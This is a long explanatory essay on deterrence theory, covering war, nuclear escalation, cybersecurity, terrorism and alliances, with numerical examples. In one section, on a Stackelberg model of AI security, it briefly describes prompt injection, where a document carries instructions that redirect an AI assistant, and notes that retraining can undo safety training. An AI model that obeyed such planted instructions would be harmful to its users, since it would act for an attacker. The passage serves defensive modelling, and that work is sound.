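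Mearsheimer argues in *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) that deterrence between large armies usually holds unless the attacker expects to win quickly and with few losses. In *Origins of the War In Ukraine* (2026), he says an attacker can choose among three strategies. A blitzkrieg aims for a quick and decisive victory, while an attrition strategy aims to win decisively but slowly, by wearing the other side down. With a limited-aims strategy, the attacker seizes some territory and then defends it. This is the easiest strategy to carry out, but it leaves the victim able to fight on, so it too tends to end in attrition. Most states therefore avoid limited-aims strategies.

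Germany's behaviour early in the Second World War fits the theory. In an interview about his book *Conventional Deterrence*, Mearsheimer (2018) says that German generals initially kept Hitler from attacking France after Poland fell in September 1939, because they were not confident of success. Germany attacked the following May, once it had a plan it thought would bring a quick victory. The delay is better evidence for deterrence than a lasting peace would be, because Hitler wanted the war throughout. In 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union expecting another quick victory, but got a war of attrition. Deterrence can therefore fail even when the defence is strong enough to win, if the attacker misjudges its chances.

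The prospect of a long war can deter both risk-neutral and cautious attackers, because a long war uses up more resources and leaves more time for things to go wrong. *Comparing Deterrence in Europe and Asia* (2021), by the Dutch think tank HCSS, adds that leaders worry that an overly costly or failed war could cause unrest at home.

If Mearsheimer is right, a defender needs to convince the attacker that no plan will bring a quick win, but doesn't need to match the attacker's army. Defences in depth and reserves that can close a breach may deter attack better than a slightly larger force at the border.

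Mearsheimer recognises exceptions. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, and Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, without expecting a decisive victory. Japan's leaders thought American economic pressure was strangling the country, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, thought only force could show Israel that Egypt had to get the Sinai back. In the first section's inequality, S was so low that even a poor chance of success looked better than peace.

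These exceptions make the theory harder to test, because it can explain an attack by an expected quick victory or, without that expectation, by intense political pressure. Unless we can measure that pressure independently of the decision to attack, few cases could count against the theory.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 does little to confirm the theory, because two competing accounts of the invasion both fit it. The usual Western view is that Russia expected a quick victory and was wrong. Mearsheimer argues that the invasion had limited aims and that the Russian government saw Ukraine's ties to NATO as a threat to Russia's existence. Russia sent at most 190,000 troops, he says, against the 1.5 million that Germany used to conquer western Poland in 1939, and sought negotiations almost at once. But a government that expected little resistance might also send a small force.

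### When war might turn nuclear

A small chance of catastrophe makes war less attractive to both the attacker and the defender, so the defender may give way without fighting. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a dispute between two nuclear-armed states over something that neither would deliberately start a nuclear war to keep. In the model, a conventional war could still become nuclear by accident. This risk grows the longer the war lasts, and wars between evenly matched armies last longest.

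The defender first chooses its conventional strength, which determines its chance w of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to try to seize the prize, and the defender decides whether to resist. Deterrence requires that war would be unprofitable for the challenger and that the defender would be willing to fight.

Let the prize be worth V to the challenger and V′ to the defender. Each side pays x per unit of time to fight, and the nuclear danger adds an expected cost of m per unit of time. With time scaled so that a war between equals lasts a quarter of a unit on average, Schram's conditions become

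w ≥ V/(x + m) and w ≥ 1 − V′/(x + m)

As m rises, it takes less defence to make war unprofitable for the challenger but more to make the defender willing to fight. Deterrence requires whichever amount is higher.

Suppose x is 10 and a nuclear exchange would cost each side 100. If m is 4, a war between equals has about a 1% chance of turning nuclear. The formulas then give:

| Value to challenger and defender | Expected nuclear cost, m | w that makes war unprofitable for the challenger | w that makes the defender willing to fight | w needed to deter |
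| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 7 and 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Nuclear danger can replace some conventional defence when both sides value the prize highly. Schram gives West Germany during the Cold War as a likely example. When neither side cares much about the prize, as Schram says of many crises outside Europe, the danger increases the conventional defence needed, because a weak defender would rather give up the prize than risk a nuclear war over it.

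This goes against the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's argument that nuclear weapons remove most of the need for large conventional forces. It also explains why a state might use overwhelming force in a minor conflict. Schram suggests that the Soviet Union may have crushed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 so decisively partly to keep the fighting short.

Only the defender can build up its forces in the model, and Schram notes that the results sometimes fail if the challenger can arm too. The results also depend on long wars being more dangerous than short ones. If a sudden, massive attack is more likely to cause nuclear escalation, overwhelming force could increase the danger.

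### Why rivals misjudge each other

An attacker acts on its beliefs about its chances of winning and its likely losses. Fearon argues that war is a gamble in which both sides suffer losses, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose they are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

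Risk aversion widens the range of possible settlements. If each side starts with wealth of $100 and has logarithmic utility, war is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed $20, so it will accept any settlement above $20.

Mistaken confidence can eliminate the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. If each side is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Fearon argues that fully rational states can disagree like this only if each knows something the other doesn't, such as how good its troops are. He then asks why they don't share what they know, since both could gain by doing so.

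His answer is that states have reasons to mislead. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to deter an attack or get a better deal. A strong state may hide its strength because an enemy that knew its plans could counter them, or because it doesn't want to look like the aggressor.

States can end up at war even if they agree on who would probably win, because one may not know how much war would cost the other. Suppose B holds $100 and A can seize part of it. B must then accept the loss or fight a war for the whole $100, which each side would win half the time. War would cost A $20. B will accept a loss of $60 if war would cost it $10, and a loss of $80 if war would cost it $30. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that war would cost B $30 and a 30% chance that it would cost B $10, seizing $60 gives A $60 for certain, while seizing $80 gives it $65 on average. A therefore seizes $80 and accepts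 a 30% chance of war.

B can't solve this by announcing that war would cost it only $10. A has no reason to believe the announcement, because B would say the same if its cost were $30, since being believed would then save it $20.

Actions that burden a state or put it at risk can be more convincing than words alone. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing troops abroad and making public commitments that leaders would suffer for breaking. An action is informative only if a weaker or less determined state might not take it. But some of these actions are convincing because they make war more likely, so a state may increase the danger to show that it means to fight.

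Germany's leaders discounted Russian warnings in July 1914 because they knew that Russia would have reason to give them even if it did not intend to fight. When Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia, the warning had little effect. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

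Ten years earlier, Russia had underestimated Japan in much the same way. Its leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and thought Japan would not dare attack. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew better than Russia how much the Japanese army had improved. Russia refused to make serious concessions because its leaders believed Japan was weaker and would have to settle for less.

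### Defences seen and unseen

A visible defence can deter an attack that the same defence would not deter if hidden. In *Securing Infrastructure Facilities*, Wu and Amin (2018) study an operator who protects several sites against one attacker, who can strike at most one. The operator's effort on a site is the probability of securing it, for example by sending inspectors at random, and a secured site is completely safe. In one version of the model, both sides choose at the same time, while in the other the attacker sees the operator's effort before deciding.

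Their example is a network of three roads on which an attack would raise the average cost of travel by 3, 2 or 1. Suppose an attack costs 0.5 and fully securing a road costs 0.3. The operator makes an attack unprofitable by securing the roads with probabilities of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.5. Their formulas give these same probabilities whether or not the attacker can see them, but the results are different:

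| | Effort unseen | Effort seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an attack | 55% | 0% |
| Operator's total expected cost | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The difference arises because the operator would like to stop paying for security once attacks stop. If the attacker can't see how much security there is, the operator could cut it without encouraging an attack. The attacker knows this, so unseen security can't deter attacks completely. Enough danger of an attack must remain to make the operator keep spending. If the attacker can see the security, any cut would invite an attack, so the operator has a reason to maintain it.

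Visibility helps the operator less as security gets more expensive. If securing a road costs between about 0.55 and 1.09, the operator can still deter attacks with visible security, but it has to put in more effort than it would if the security were hidden. Above 1.09, deterrence costs too much, and the attacker strikes whether or not it can see the security.

In this model, the attacker sees how likely the operator is to secure each road, but not which roads it has secured that day. The operator can therefore publish the number of inspections while keeping the schedule secret. Many real defences can also be partly revealed. A bank, for example, can let people know that it has guards and alarms without showing them the wiring.

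### When hiding a defence helps

Uncertainty about the strength of a defence doesn't always discourage attackers. An attacker that thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8 should treat it as 0.6, unless it especially dislikes unknown odds. Hiding a defence can still prevent the attacker from choosing its targets or adjusting its effort to fit them.

In the ratio contest from the previous section, with a prize of 100, r = 1, c = 1 and a fixed cost of 4, deterrence requires a defence of 64. Suppose half of the possible targets have a defence of 49 and the rest have 100. An attacker that can tell them apart attacks the weaker ones and gains 5 each time. If it can't, the strong targets protect the weak ones, because its best attack loses about 0.7 on average and it therefore attacks none of them.

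If the defences are 25 and 81 instead, hiding them backfires. The attacker can gain about 8 on average by attacking any target, including strong ones it would have avoided if it had seen their defences. Strong targets would therefore rather reveal their defences, and once they do, the attacker can infer that targets still hiding theirs are weak.

Strong defenders may still keep a defence secret if revealing it would help someone defeat it. A thick wall still obstructs attackers who know about it, but a hidden trap is useless once they know where it is. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* adds that a hidden defence keeps its value only if attackers learn nothing from each attempt. An intruder who finds a covered pit can avoid it next time or warn others, while one who never notices a camera learns nothing about it. Secrecy therefore loses its value faster against the repeated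 attempts in Ebel and Mitra's model if each failure reveals something about the system.

Some defenders can deter attacks by pretending to be a different type. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes models in which a defender chooses between short-term and long-term security spending and decides how much to reveal. If attacks are expensive and the attacker can't see the defender's past choices, an expensive short-term defence can be enough to deter the attacker.

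Secrecy has a clearer advantage once an attacker has broken in. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) considers an intruder already moving through a computer network, and treats completely hidden protection as the defender's best case. It is too late to discourage the break-in, so the defender wants the intruder to run into protection it does not expect.

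### Threats that nobody can check

Cyber weapons are especially hard to display because many exploit unknown flaws in software. Showing the weapon to an opponent would let the opponent fix the flaw. In *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), Welburn, Grana and Schwindt ask whether a defender can still achieve deterrence by punishment when its claims about its power to retaliate are free to make and impossible to verify.

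The defender in the model has either a high or a low capability, which only it knows. It claims to have one or the other, and the attacker decides whether to attack. The defender then gets an unreliable signal of whether it was attacked and decides whether to retaliate, so it may retaliate when there was no attack. Always telling the truth can't be an equilibrium, because one type of defender would gain by imitating the other. But a mixture of true and false claims can still give the attacker some information.

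In one numerical example, the chance of an attack falls from 77.2% when the attacker ignores the claims to 71.5% when the claims carry some information. In another, the chance rises from 26.0% to 72.9%, but the defender's average payoff improves slightly, from −0.260 to −0.249. The defender retaliates against an innocent party less often, and more of the attacks come when its capability is high and it gains most from retaliating.

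The claims invite attacks in the second example because a defender that has claimed high capability always retaliates, even if it has not been attacked. The attacker has little reason to hold back, since it will be punished either way. This violates Schelling's condition for coercion, that the target must be able to avoid the pain by complying. The attacker attacks about 96% of the time after a claim of high capability, compared with 31% after a claim of low capability.

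Each example compares two equilibria, but the model does not explain how the two sides would settle on either. It also assumes that the defender benefits from retaliating correctly, so the defender loses less from being attacked. A defender that relies on denial needs such claims less if it can show the attacker defences that would still work once the attacker has seen them.

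## Recovery, weak points and diverted attacks

An attacker that breaks in may still gain little if the defender recovers quickly. Suppose that breaking into a company's network costs 40, succeeds half the time, and brings the attacker 10 a day until the company recovers. If recovery takes T days, the attack is worth on average

0.5 × 10T − 40

The attacker gains on average only if recovery takes more than eight days. If a company needs two weeks to recover, the attacker gains an average of 30. If the company needs only six days, the attacker loses an average of 10, even though half of its attempts to break in still succeed.

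A company that needs two weeks to recover could deter the same attacker by denial instead of resilience if it cut the chance of a break-in from 50% to below 29%. Whether that is cheaper than learning to recover in six days depends on the company.

Recovery also has to include fixing the flaw that let the attacker in. If a second attack through the same flaw costs the attacker 5 instead of 40, with the same chance of success, it is worthwhile unless the company recovers from it within a day.

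### Finding flaws and ending breaches

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats prevention and recovery as separate investments. The paper is about AI systems, which an attacker can sometimes subvert with text alone. For example, a document might contain instructions that redirect an AI assistant as it reads. The defender invests in advance in discovery, which means finding and fixing a flaw before anyone exploits it, and in repair, which means ending a breach that has already begun. The attacker sees how good the defender is at both, then decides how hard to search for the flaw.

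The two sides race to find it. Suppose the defender finds flaws at a rate m, so that one takes 1/m weeks on average, and the attacker searches at a rate a. The attacker gets there first with probability a/(a + m). It then gains v a week until the defender repairs the system, which takes 1/μ weeks on average. If each unit of search costs c, the attacker expects to gain

(v/μ) × a/(a + m) − ca

This is the ratio contest with r = 1 and no fixed cost, for a prize of v/μ. The price of deterrence in that contest is V/c, so the attacker gives up when

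mμ ≥ v/c

Doubling the speed of repair halves the discovery the defender needs, and the reverse is also true.

In Majumdar and Chavan's experiments, the discovery and repair rates both start at 1, the attacker gains 4 a week, and c is 1, so the product of the two rates must reach 4 to deter the attacker. If each unit added to the discovery rate costs 0.6 and each unit added to the repair rate costs 1.2, deterrence costs 1.8 through discovery alone and 3.6 through repair alone. The cheapest mix raises discovery to 2.83 and repair to 1.41, and costs 1.59. Whenever the cheapest option raises both rates, the discovery rate times its unit cost equals the repair rate times its unit cost (1.70 for both here).

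The defender may still prefer to put up with some attacks. If a breach costs it 8 a week, the formulas give these results:

| Unit cost of discovery | Unit cost of repair | Best policy | Chance of a breach | Average length of a breach (weeks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | buy nothing | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 8 | discovery only | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | repair only | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 2 | some of each | 0.33 | 0.61 |
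| 0.6 | 1.2 | enough of each to deter | 0 | no breaches |

With these values, deterrence is the best policy if a unit of discovery costs 1 or less, or a unit of repair costs 0.25 or less. The defender should buy nothing if a unit of discovery costs at least 2 and a unit of repair at least 6. In the fourth row, the defender does better to spend 1.40 and accept an expected loss of 1.63 than to spend 3.43 on deterrence.

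Cheaper repair can shorten breaches without making them less common. If discovery costs 1.5 and the cost of repair falls from 5 to 2, the defender buys more repair and less discovery. The chance of a breach stays at one in three, but the average breach shortens from 0.97 weeks to 0.61. A company that counted only its breaches would wrongly conclude that the investment in repair had achieved nothing.

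Majumdar and Chavan chose these values for illustration, so the values aren't evidence of whether attacks on real AI systems take so few resources that deterrence isn't worthwhile. In the model, the attacker also commits all the resources for its search at the start. An attacker that could stop spending resources as soon as it found a flaw, or lost the race, would be harder to deter.

### Prevention and recovery on a fixed budget

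A defender with a fixed budget has to give up some prevention to pay for faster recovery. Paarporn and Xu, in *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests*, model this choice for a defender with several computers. Each computer's chance of compromise follows the ratio form with r = 1, and spending on recovery shortens the time it stays compromised. The defender can't see which computers the attacker has taken over, so it must allocate both kinds of spending in advance. It tries to minimise the total time its computers are compromised, giving more weight to the valuable ones.

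Take a single computer and a budget of 10. In a simple case of the model, spending x on recovery makes the average compromise last 1 + 1/x days, so even unlimited spending can't bring it below one day. The best division then depends on the attacker's budget:

| Attacker's budget | Spent on prevention | Spent on recovery | Chance of compromise | Expected days compromised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
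| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 38 | 4 | 6 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| 110 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Against a much stronger attacker, prevention barely changes the odds of a compromise, so the defender does better to recover from one faster. In Paarporn and Xu's model, the attacker gains nothing by saving its budget, so it never holds back, and the defender can only limit the damage. If the attacker could keep what it didn't spend, faster recovery would also make some attacks unprofitable.

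### When fast recovery does not deter

Majumdar and Chavan model an attacker who earns money only while the breach lasts. But many attackers get what they want at once. For example, a thief who copies a customer database in the first hour loses nothing when the company restores its systems the next morning.

In the opening example, suppose a successful break-in also brings an immediate gain of B. The attack then pays whenever

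T > 8 − B/10

If B is 50, the company has to recover within three days. If B is more than 80, even instant recovery won't deter the attacker, and the company has to make breaking in harder or more expensive.

An attacker that wants damage for its own sake may get most of what it wants from the immediate harm. *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), a review of research on terrorism, reports that the average developed economy can withstand attacks with little effect on growth, investment or consumption, though sustained campaigns in smaller economies are the exception. Terrorists attack developed countries anyway. If they want to kill people or attract attention, they lose little when the economy recovers quickly. They may still care about the chance that an attack fails, so denial can deter them even when resilience doesn't.

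### Flaws that keep appearing

A defender that keeps finding and fixing flaws might hope to run out of them. Majumdar and Chavan prove that it will, provided that the number of possible attacks is finite and three other conditions hold. Testing must always have some minimum chance of finding each remaining flaw, every repair must work, and later changes must not undo earlier repairs. If there are N possible attacks and each round of testing finds any given one with probability at least e, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most

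N(1 − e)^t

If a defender has a 1% chance per round of covering each of 1,000 possible attacks, it can be 99% sure of having covered them all after about 1,150 rounds.

Repairs that block whole families of attacks can greatly shorten the time needed to block every attack. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each round tests one at random. If each repair blocks only the attack tested, blocking all of them takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten families of 100 and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29.

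New abilities can add new attacks, though. An AI model that can read longer texts is open to attacks that would not have fitted into shorter ones. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender can still expect to cover each attack eventually, but may never have covered all of them at once, and an intruder needs only one that works. Suppose five new attacks become possible each round, and testing finds each uncovered attack with a 10% chance per round. Any particular attack has a 99.5% chance of being covered within 50 rounds, but after the first few dozen rounds, about 50 attacks still work at any given time.

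The requirement that repairs last is also hard to meet. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further training disrupted an AI model's earlier safety training. They recommend keeping every past attack as a test that each new version must pass, along with harmless requests that it must not block.

### Defences with many weak points

If ten points each hold with probability 0.95, and the attacker tries them all, the chance that all ten hold is only 0.60 (assuming one point's failure doesn't affect the others). For all ten to hold with probability 0.95, each must hold with probability 0.995. An attacker that can make only one attempt does no better against ten equally strong points than against one, but it will pick a weak point if it can find one.

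Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a defender that must hold every front against an attacker that needs to win only one. With many fronts, the defender's average payoff is zero, even if it has an advantage on each. The defender sometimes surrenders without any effort.

For example, suppose both sides choose their efforts at the same time, each values victory at 100 units of effort, and each front is a ratio contest with r = 1. With one front, each side uses 25 units and the defender nets 25. With two fronts, each side uses 12.5 units on each. The defender holds both fronts, and so wins, one time in four, so its average winnings of 25 only equal the effort it uses. With three fronts, the same kind of fight would leave it 6.25 units worse off than surrendering. If a unit of defence counted for as much as four units of attack, the defender would break even at five fronts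 instead of two.

A defender with three equal fronts has to be unpredictable, sometimes fighting and sometimes surrendering. If the defender always surrendered, the attacker would send almost nobody, and defending would become worthwhile again.

When the defender builds first, having more weak points multiplies the defence needed to deter attack. In the earlier example with a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 4, deterring an attack on one point takes a defence of 64. With ten such points, deterrence takes 640 if the attacker pays the fixed cost at each point it attacks and wins the whole prize by breaking through at any one of them. The defender may do better to remove some of the points. Stupak (2023), in *Secure and efficient networks*, finds that the safest layout for a network is a star, in which every computer connects only to a well-protected centre. But the star is also the least efficient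 layout, and in most circumstances the defender prefers a more connected one.

### When different defenders hold each point

In *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, Chowdhury and Topolyan study a different case, in which each point has its own defender. They assume that a group of defenders is only as strong as its weakest member, while a group of attackers is as strong as its strongest. One of their examples is computer viruses, since a single virus that gets through can infect a whole system.

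All the defenders then make the same effort, because nobody gains by being stronger than the weakest. The attackers leave all the effort to one of them. If everyone values the prize at 100, the defenders can each spend 25. The active attacker then also spends 25, and each side wins half the time. But the defenders can also get stuck at a lower level, such as 1 each, where the attacker spends 9 and wins nine times in ten. No defender gains by spending more alone, even though each nets only 9 on average, compared with 25 if they all spend 25. Chowdhury and Topolyan show that only the higher level is stable if defenders can agree to change their efforts together.

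One member that cares less about the prize can weaken the whole coalition. If a single defender values the prize at 25 while everyone else values it at 100, the most each defender will spend falls from 25 to 4, and the attacker wins four times in five. The other defenders would then have good reason to pay for that member's defences.

### Sending the attacker to someone else

Defenders who don't depend on one another can have the opposite problem and spend too much. Suppose a thief will rob one of two warehouses and chooses the easier one, or picks at random if they are alike. A robbery succeeds 40% of the time and costs the owner 100, so each owner expects to lose 20. If one owner spends 1 on a slightly better lock, the thief robs the neighbour instead. The first owner then expects to lose nothing to robbery, while the neighbour expects to lose 40. Their combined expected loss from robbery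 is still 40, so together they are worse off by the 1 spent on the lock. The neighbour now has the same reason to buy an even better lock.

In *Defending Multiple Terrorist Targets*, Lee (2013) analyses this race with any number of identical targets. A terrorist group learns what an operation would cost and decides whether to start one. The targets then invest in protection without knowing the group's decision. If there is an operation, the group attacks the weakest target. Fixed levels of protection would not be stable, because each target would want slightly more than the others, so the targets choose their levels at random from a range.

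Lee compares competing targets with targets that coordinate their spending. Facing the same threat, even the least protected competing target would have better protection than the coordinating targets would choose. The extra spending makes attacks less common, but it costs the targets as a group more than the reduction is worth to them.

Even when targets coordinate, they have little reason to keep paying for protection once they believe an attack is unlikely. Wu and Amin's operator had the same problem when its security was unseen. If the targets could commit to protection in advance, they would invest more than under coordination alone, and there would be fewer attacks.

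The targets could solve both problems with a binding contract to share the losses from attacks, as long as the best outcome for them still involves some attacks. Lee finds that this contract has to reward the intended victim of a failed attack, or the targets would have too little reason to invest. That is hard to arrange when the police stop a plot early and nobody can prove where the attack would have happened. A government can require its cities or companies to join the contract, but countries have to agree to it, and each could gain by leaving and protecting itself slightly better than the rest.

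### How one planner would divide the budget

A single planner responsible for every target has no interest in moving an attack from one to another. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, examines how such a planner should divide a budget when the attacker responds to its choices. In *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), Powell criticised the United States government's method of allocating money by risk because it did not treat terrorists as fully strategic. Once the government protects one site, the attacker looks for another where defence is weak and the gain is high.

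The planner's best approach, when defending one site does nothing for the others, is to spend first on the site that offers the attacker the most. It continues until that site is no more attractive than the next, then spends on both, and so on. Suppose three sites are worth 100, 60 and 30 to both sides, and x units of defence reduce the chance of a successful attack to 10/(10 + x). This table compares two ways to spend 20 units:

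| Value of site | Defence in proportion to value | Expected loss if attacked | Planner's best division | Expected loss if attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10.5 | 48.7 | 15 | 40 |
| 60 | 6.3 | 36.8 | 5 | 40 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 22.8 | 0 | 30 |

Under the proportional division, the attacker attacks the first site and gains 48.7 on average before costs. Under the best division, it can gain no more than 40 at any site. If an attack costs 45, only the best division deters it, although both use the same budget. The planner leaves the third site undefended because it would be a poor target even without defences.

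Powell also considers spending that protects all sites at once, such as border defence or intelligence. If a border force stopped a quarter of attackers before they reached any site, the most an attacker could expect to gain would fall from 40 to 30. Getting the same result by protecting individual sites would take another 13.3 units, so the border force is the better choice if it costs less than that. It also gives the attacker no reason to switch to another site, unless some targets lie outside the border.

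Natural disasters call for a different calculation from attacks because they don't shift to weaker targets in response to defences. Zhuang and Bier (2007) propose a model for dividing money between protection from disasters and protection from terrorists who adjust their efforts. They argue that planning for all hazards together usually ignores how terrorists will respond.

The calculation is less certain when the planner doesn't know what the attacker wants. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier 2005) studies a defender who faces this uncertainty and whose allocation the attacker can see. If the third site in the table is a monument worth 60 to the attacker, leaving it undefended offers an average gain of 60, and an attack costing 45 becomes worthwhile. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell 2007), a defender that knows which of its sites is especially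 vulnerable faces a different dilemma, because an attacker that sees heavy spending there may work out where the weakness is.

### When both sides invest more

Covering every weak point is expensive, so the balance between attack and defence can depend on how much both sides spend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that in many conflicts, as both sides spend more, the increase helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

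They begin with a land invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its troops evenly along the border, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. Only so many troops can usefully fight at one point. Suppose there are ten points, the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it has to overcome, and one unit is the largest force that fits at a point. Equal armies then give these results:

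| Size of each army | Force that breaks through |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

When armies are small, the defender can hold the border only thinly, and a larger attacking force can exploit more of the gaps. Once the defender has half a unit at every point, even the densest possible attack fails. The same logic helps explain the Normandy landings in 1944. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so German forces had to cover many beaches. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany might have defended every likely beach properly.

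Software flaws follow a similar pattern. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random, the attacker finds, on average, nine that the defender has missed. If each side finds 50, that number rises to 25. It falls back to nine when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. The security researcher Eric Rescorla has argued that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, so looking for flaws does little to protect a system. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, his argument holds when both sides search little, but not when they search a lot.

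They therefore expected better automated tools for finding flaws, including AI-based ones, to help attackers at first and defenders in the long run. The advantage could shift to defenders sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, because defenders would then fix more of the flaws that attackers would have used.

The argument holds only if the defender can cover every point and full coverage stops nearly all attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible for missile defence. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target, ten interceptors facing ten missiles let one through on average, and 100 facing 100 let ten through. To do better, a ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might come closer because they can hover, coordinate and engage several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel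 and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

An attacker also has to pay for its larger effort, so it may give up before the defender has covered everything. In the software example, suppose finding any flaw costs the attacker 3, and a flaw is worth 10 if the defender has missed it and nothing otherwise. Searching stops being profitable once the defender has found 70 of the 100 flaws, however many the attacker could find. But if new versions keep adding flaws, the defender has to find them quickly enough to stay above 70%. If it stays at 50%, the attacker can keep searching at a profit indefinitely.

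## Pooling defence in a coalition

A country that can't afford enough defence to deter an attack alone may still be safe if others have promised to fight alongside it. In the ratio contest with a prize of 100, a fixed cost of 4 and c = 1, a country needs a defence of 64 to deter an attack. If it has only 20, an attacker can commit about 25 units of effort, win 55% of the time and gain about 27 on average. If three allies with 20 each are certain to join the fight, the attacker faces a combined defence of 80 and loses 2.9 on average, even with its best plan.

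Four countries would need a total of 256 units of defence to deter attacks separately, but only 64 if they pool their forces. This assumes that the attacker can strike only one of them at a time and that each member's forces can reach the others. The margin in this example is thin, though, because if one ally drops out, the defence falls to 60 and the attacker can gain about 1.

### Allies who may not come

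Allies don't always fight. Suppose each of the three allies fights with a probability of 0.75, independently of the others. The defence then averages 65, slightly more than deterrence requires, but the attacker still attacks. If it commits 15.6 units of effort before learning which allies will fight, it wins 20.2% of the time. After subtracting that effort and the fixed cost, it expects to gain about 0.6.

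This happens because the attacker's chance of winning is convex in the defence: each extra unit of defence lowers it by less than the unit before. An attacker with an effort of 15.6 has a 19.4% chance of winning against a steady defence of 65. Removing 20 units of defence raises that chance by 6.4 percentage points, while adding 20 lowers it by only 3.8. A defence that varies therefore gives the attacker a better chance, on average, than a steady defence of the same average size.

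The attacker does better still if the allies all come or all stay away:

| Defence the attacker faces | Average defence | Attacker's best expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 for certain | 65 | −0.2 |
| Each ally comes with probability 0.75, independently | 65 | 0.6 |
| All three come with probability 0.75, otherwise none | 65 | 3.6 |

If the allies decide independently, each has to be about 79% likely to come before the attack stops being profitable. If they act as a block, the block has to be about 89% likely to come. Adding a fourth ally with the same strength and a 75% chance of coming deters the attack if the allies decide independently, but an attacker facing a block can still gain about 1.5. A coalition is therefore weaker than its size suggests if its members all depend on one leader or would all be distracted by the same crisis elsewhere.

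If an attacker could learn, before committing anything, which allies would come, it would attack only when at least one was staying away. In the independent case, it would then gain 2.2 on average. Allies can reduce this danger by stationing troops in the threatened country beforehand, because those troops would be in the fight from the start.

### Who pays for the defence

The members also have to agree on who provides the 64 units. Suppose four members start with nothing, and each would lose 40 in the attack that followed if they fell short. If the other three contribute 16 each, the fourth does better to contribute its 16 than to lose 40. But if nobody else contributes, a single member would have to provide all 64 to avoid losing 40, so it contributes nothing either. Both outcomes are stable, although the members lose 160 in total when nobody contributes and give up only 64 when they all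 do.

Many unequal divisions are also stable, as long as no member pays more than 40. For example, two members might pay 32 each while the other two pay nothing. If one member stood to lose 70, it would pay all 64 alone, so the others could safely refuse to help. Members can raise the full 64 more easily by pledging money that is due only if the pledges add up to 64, since a member then loses no money if the others hold back.

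The threshold is sharp here because everyone knows exactly how much defence will deter the attacker. Without that certainty, each extra unit of defence makes everyone a little safer. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) analysed this case in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treating deterrence as a public good, which benefits every member whether or not it has contributed. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with the same costs of defence. Big Atlantis values each extra unit more because it has more to protect.

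To illustrate their argument with numbers, suppose d units of defence are worth 20√d to Big Atlantis and 10√d to Little Atlantis, and each unit costs 1. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 100 units and Little Atlantis 25. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis still wants 100 units in total, which is more than Little Atlantis would buy for itself, so Big Atlantis pays for everything. Their combined gain would be greatest with 225 units, but neither has a reason to buy the additional 125.

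If countries also cared how much money they had left for other purposes, Big Atlantis would become less willing to spend as its bill grew, so Little Atlantis would contribute something. Olson and Zeckhauser show that the larger ally would still carry more than its share. The larger ally gains little by threatening to leave the smaller one undefended, because it would lose more than it saved if the smaller one fell to the enemy.

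They also found circumstances that weaken free riding. In an all-out war, a country may put everything it can spare into defence, however much its allies provide. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces were growing. A country may also want forces for purposes of its own, as Portugal did in Angola. Oddly, this means that allies who distrust one another may build larger forces than allies who get on well, although they will coordinate them less efficiently.

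### Burden sharing in NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on the 14 NATO members that had armed forces in 1964. They ranked the members by national income and by the share of that income spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, which is unlikely to arise by chance. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal was the main exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share. Leaving it out raises the correlation to about 0.73.

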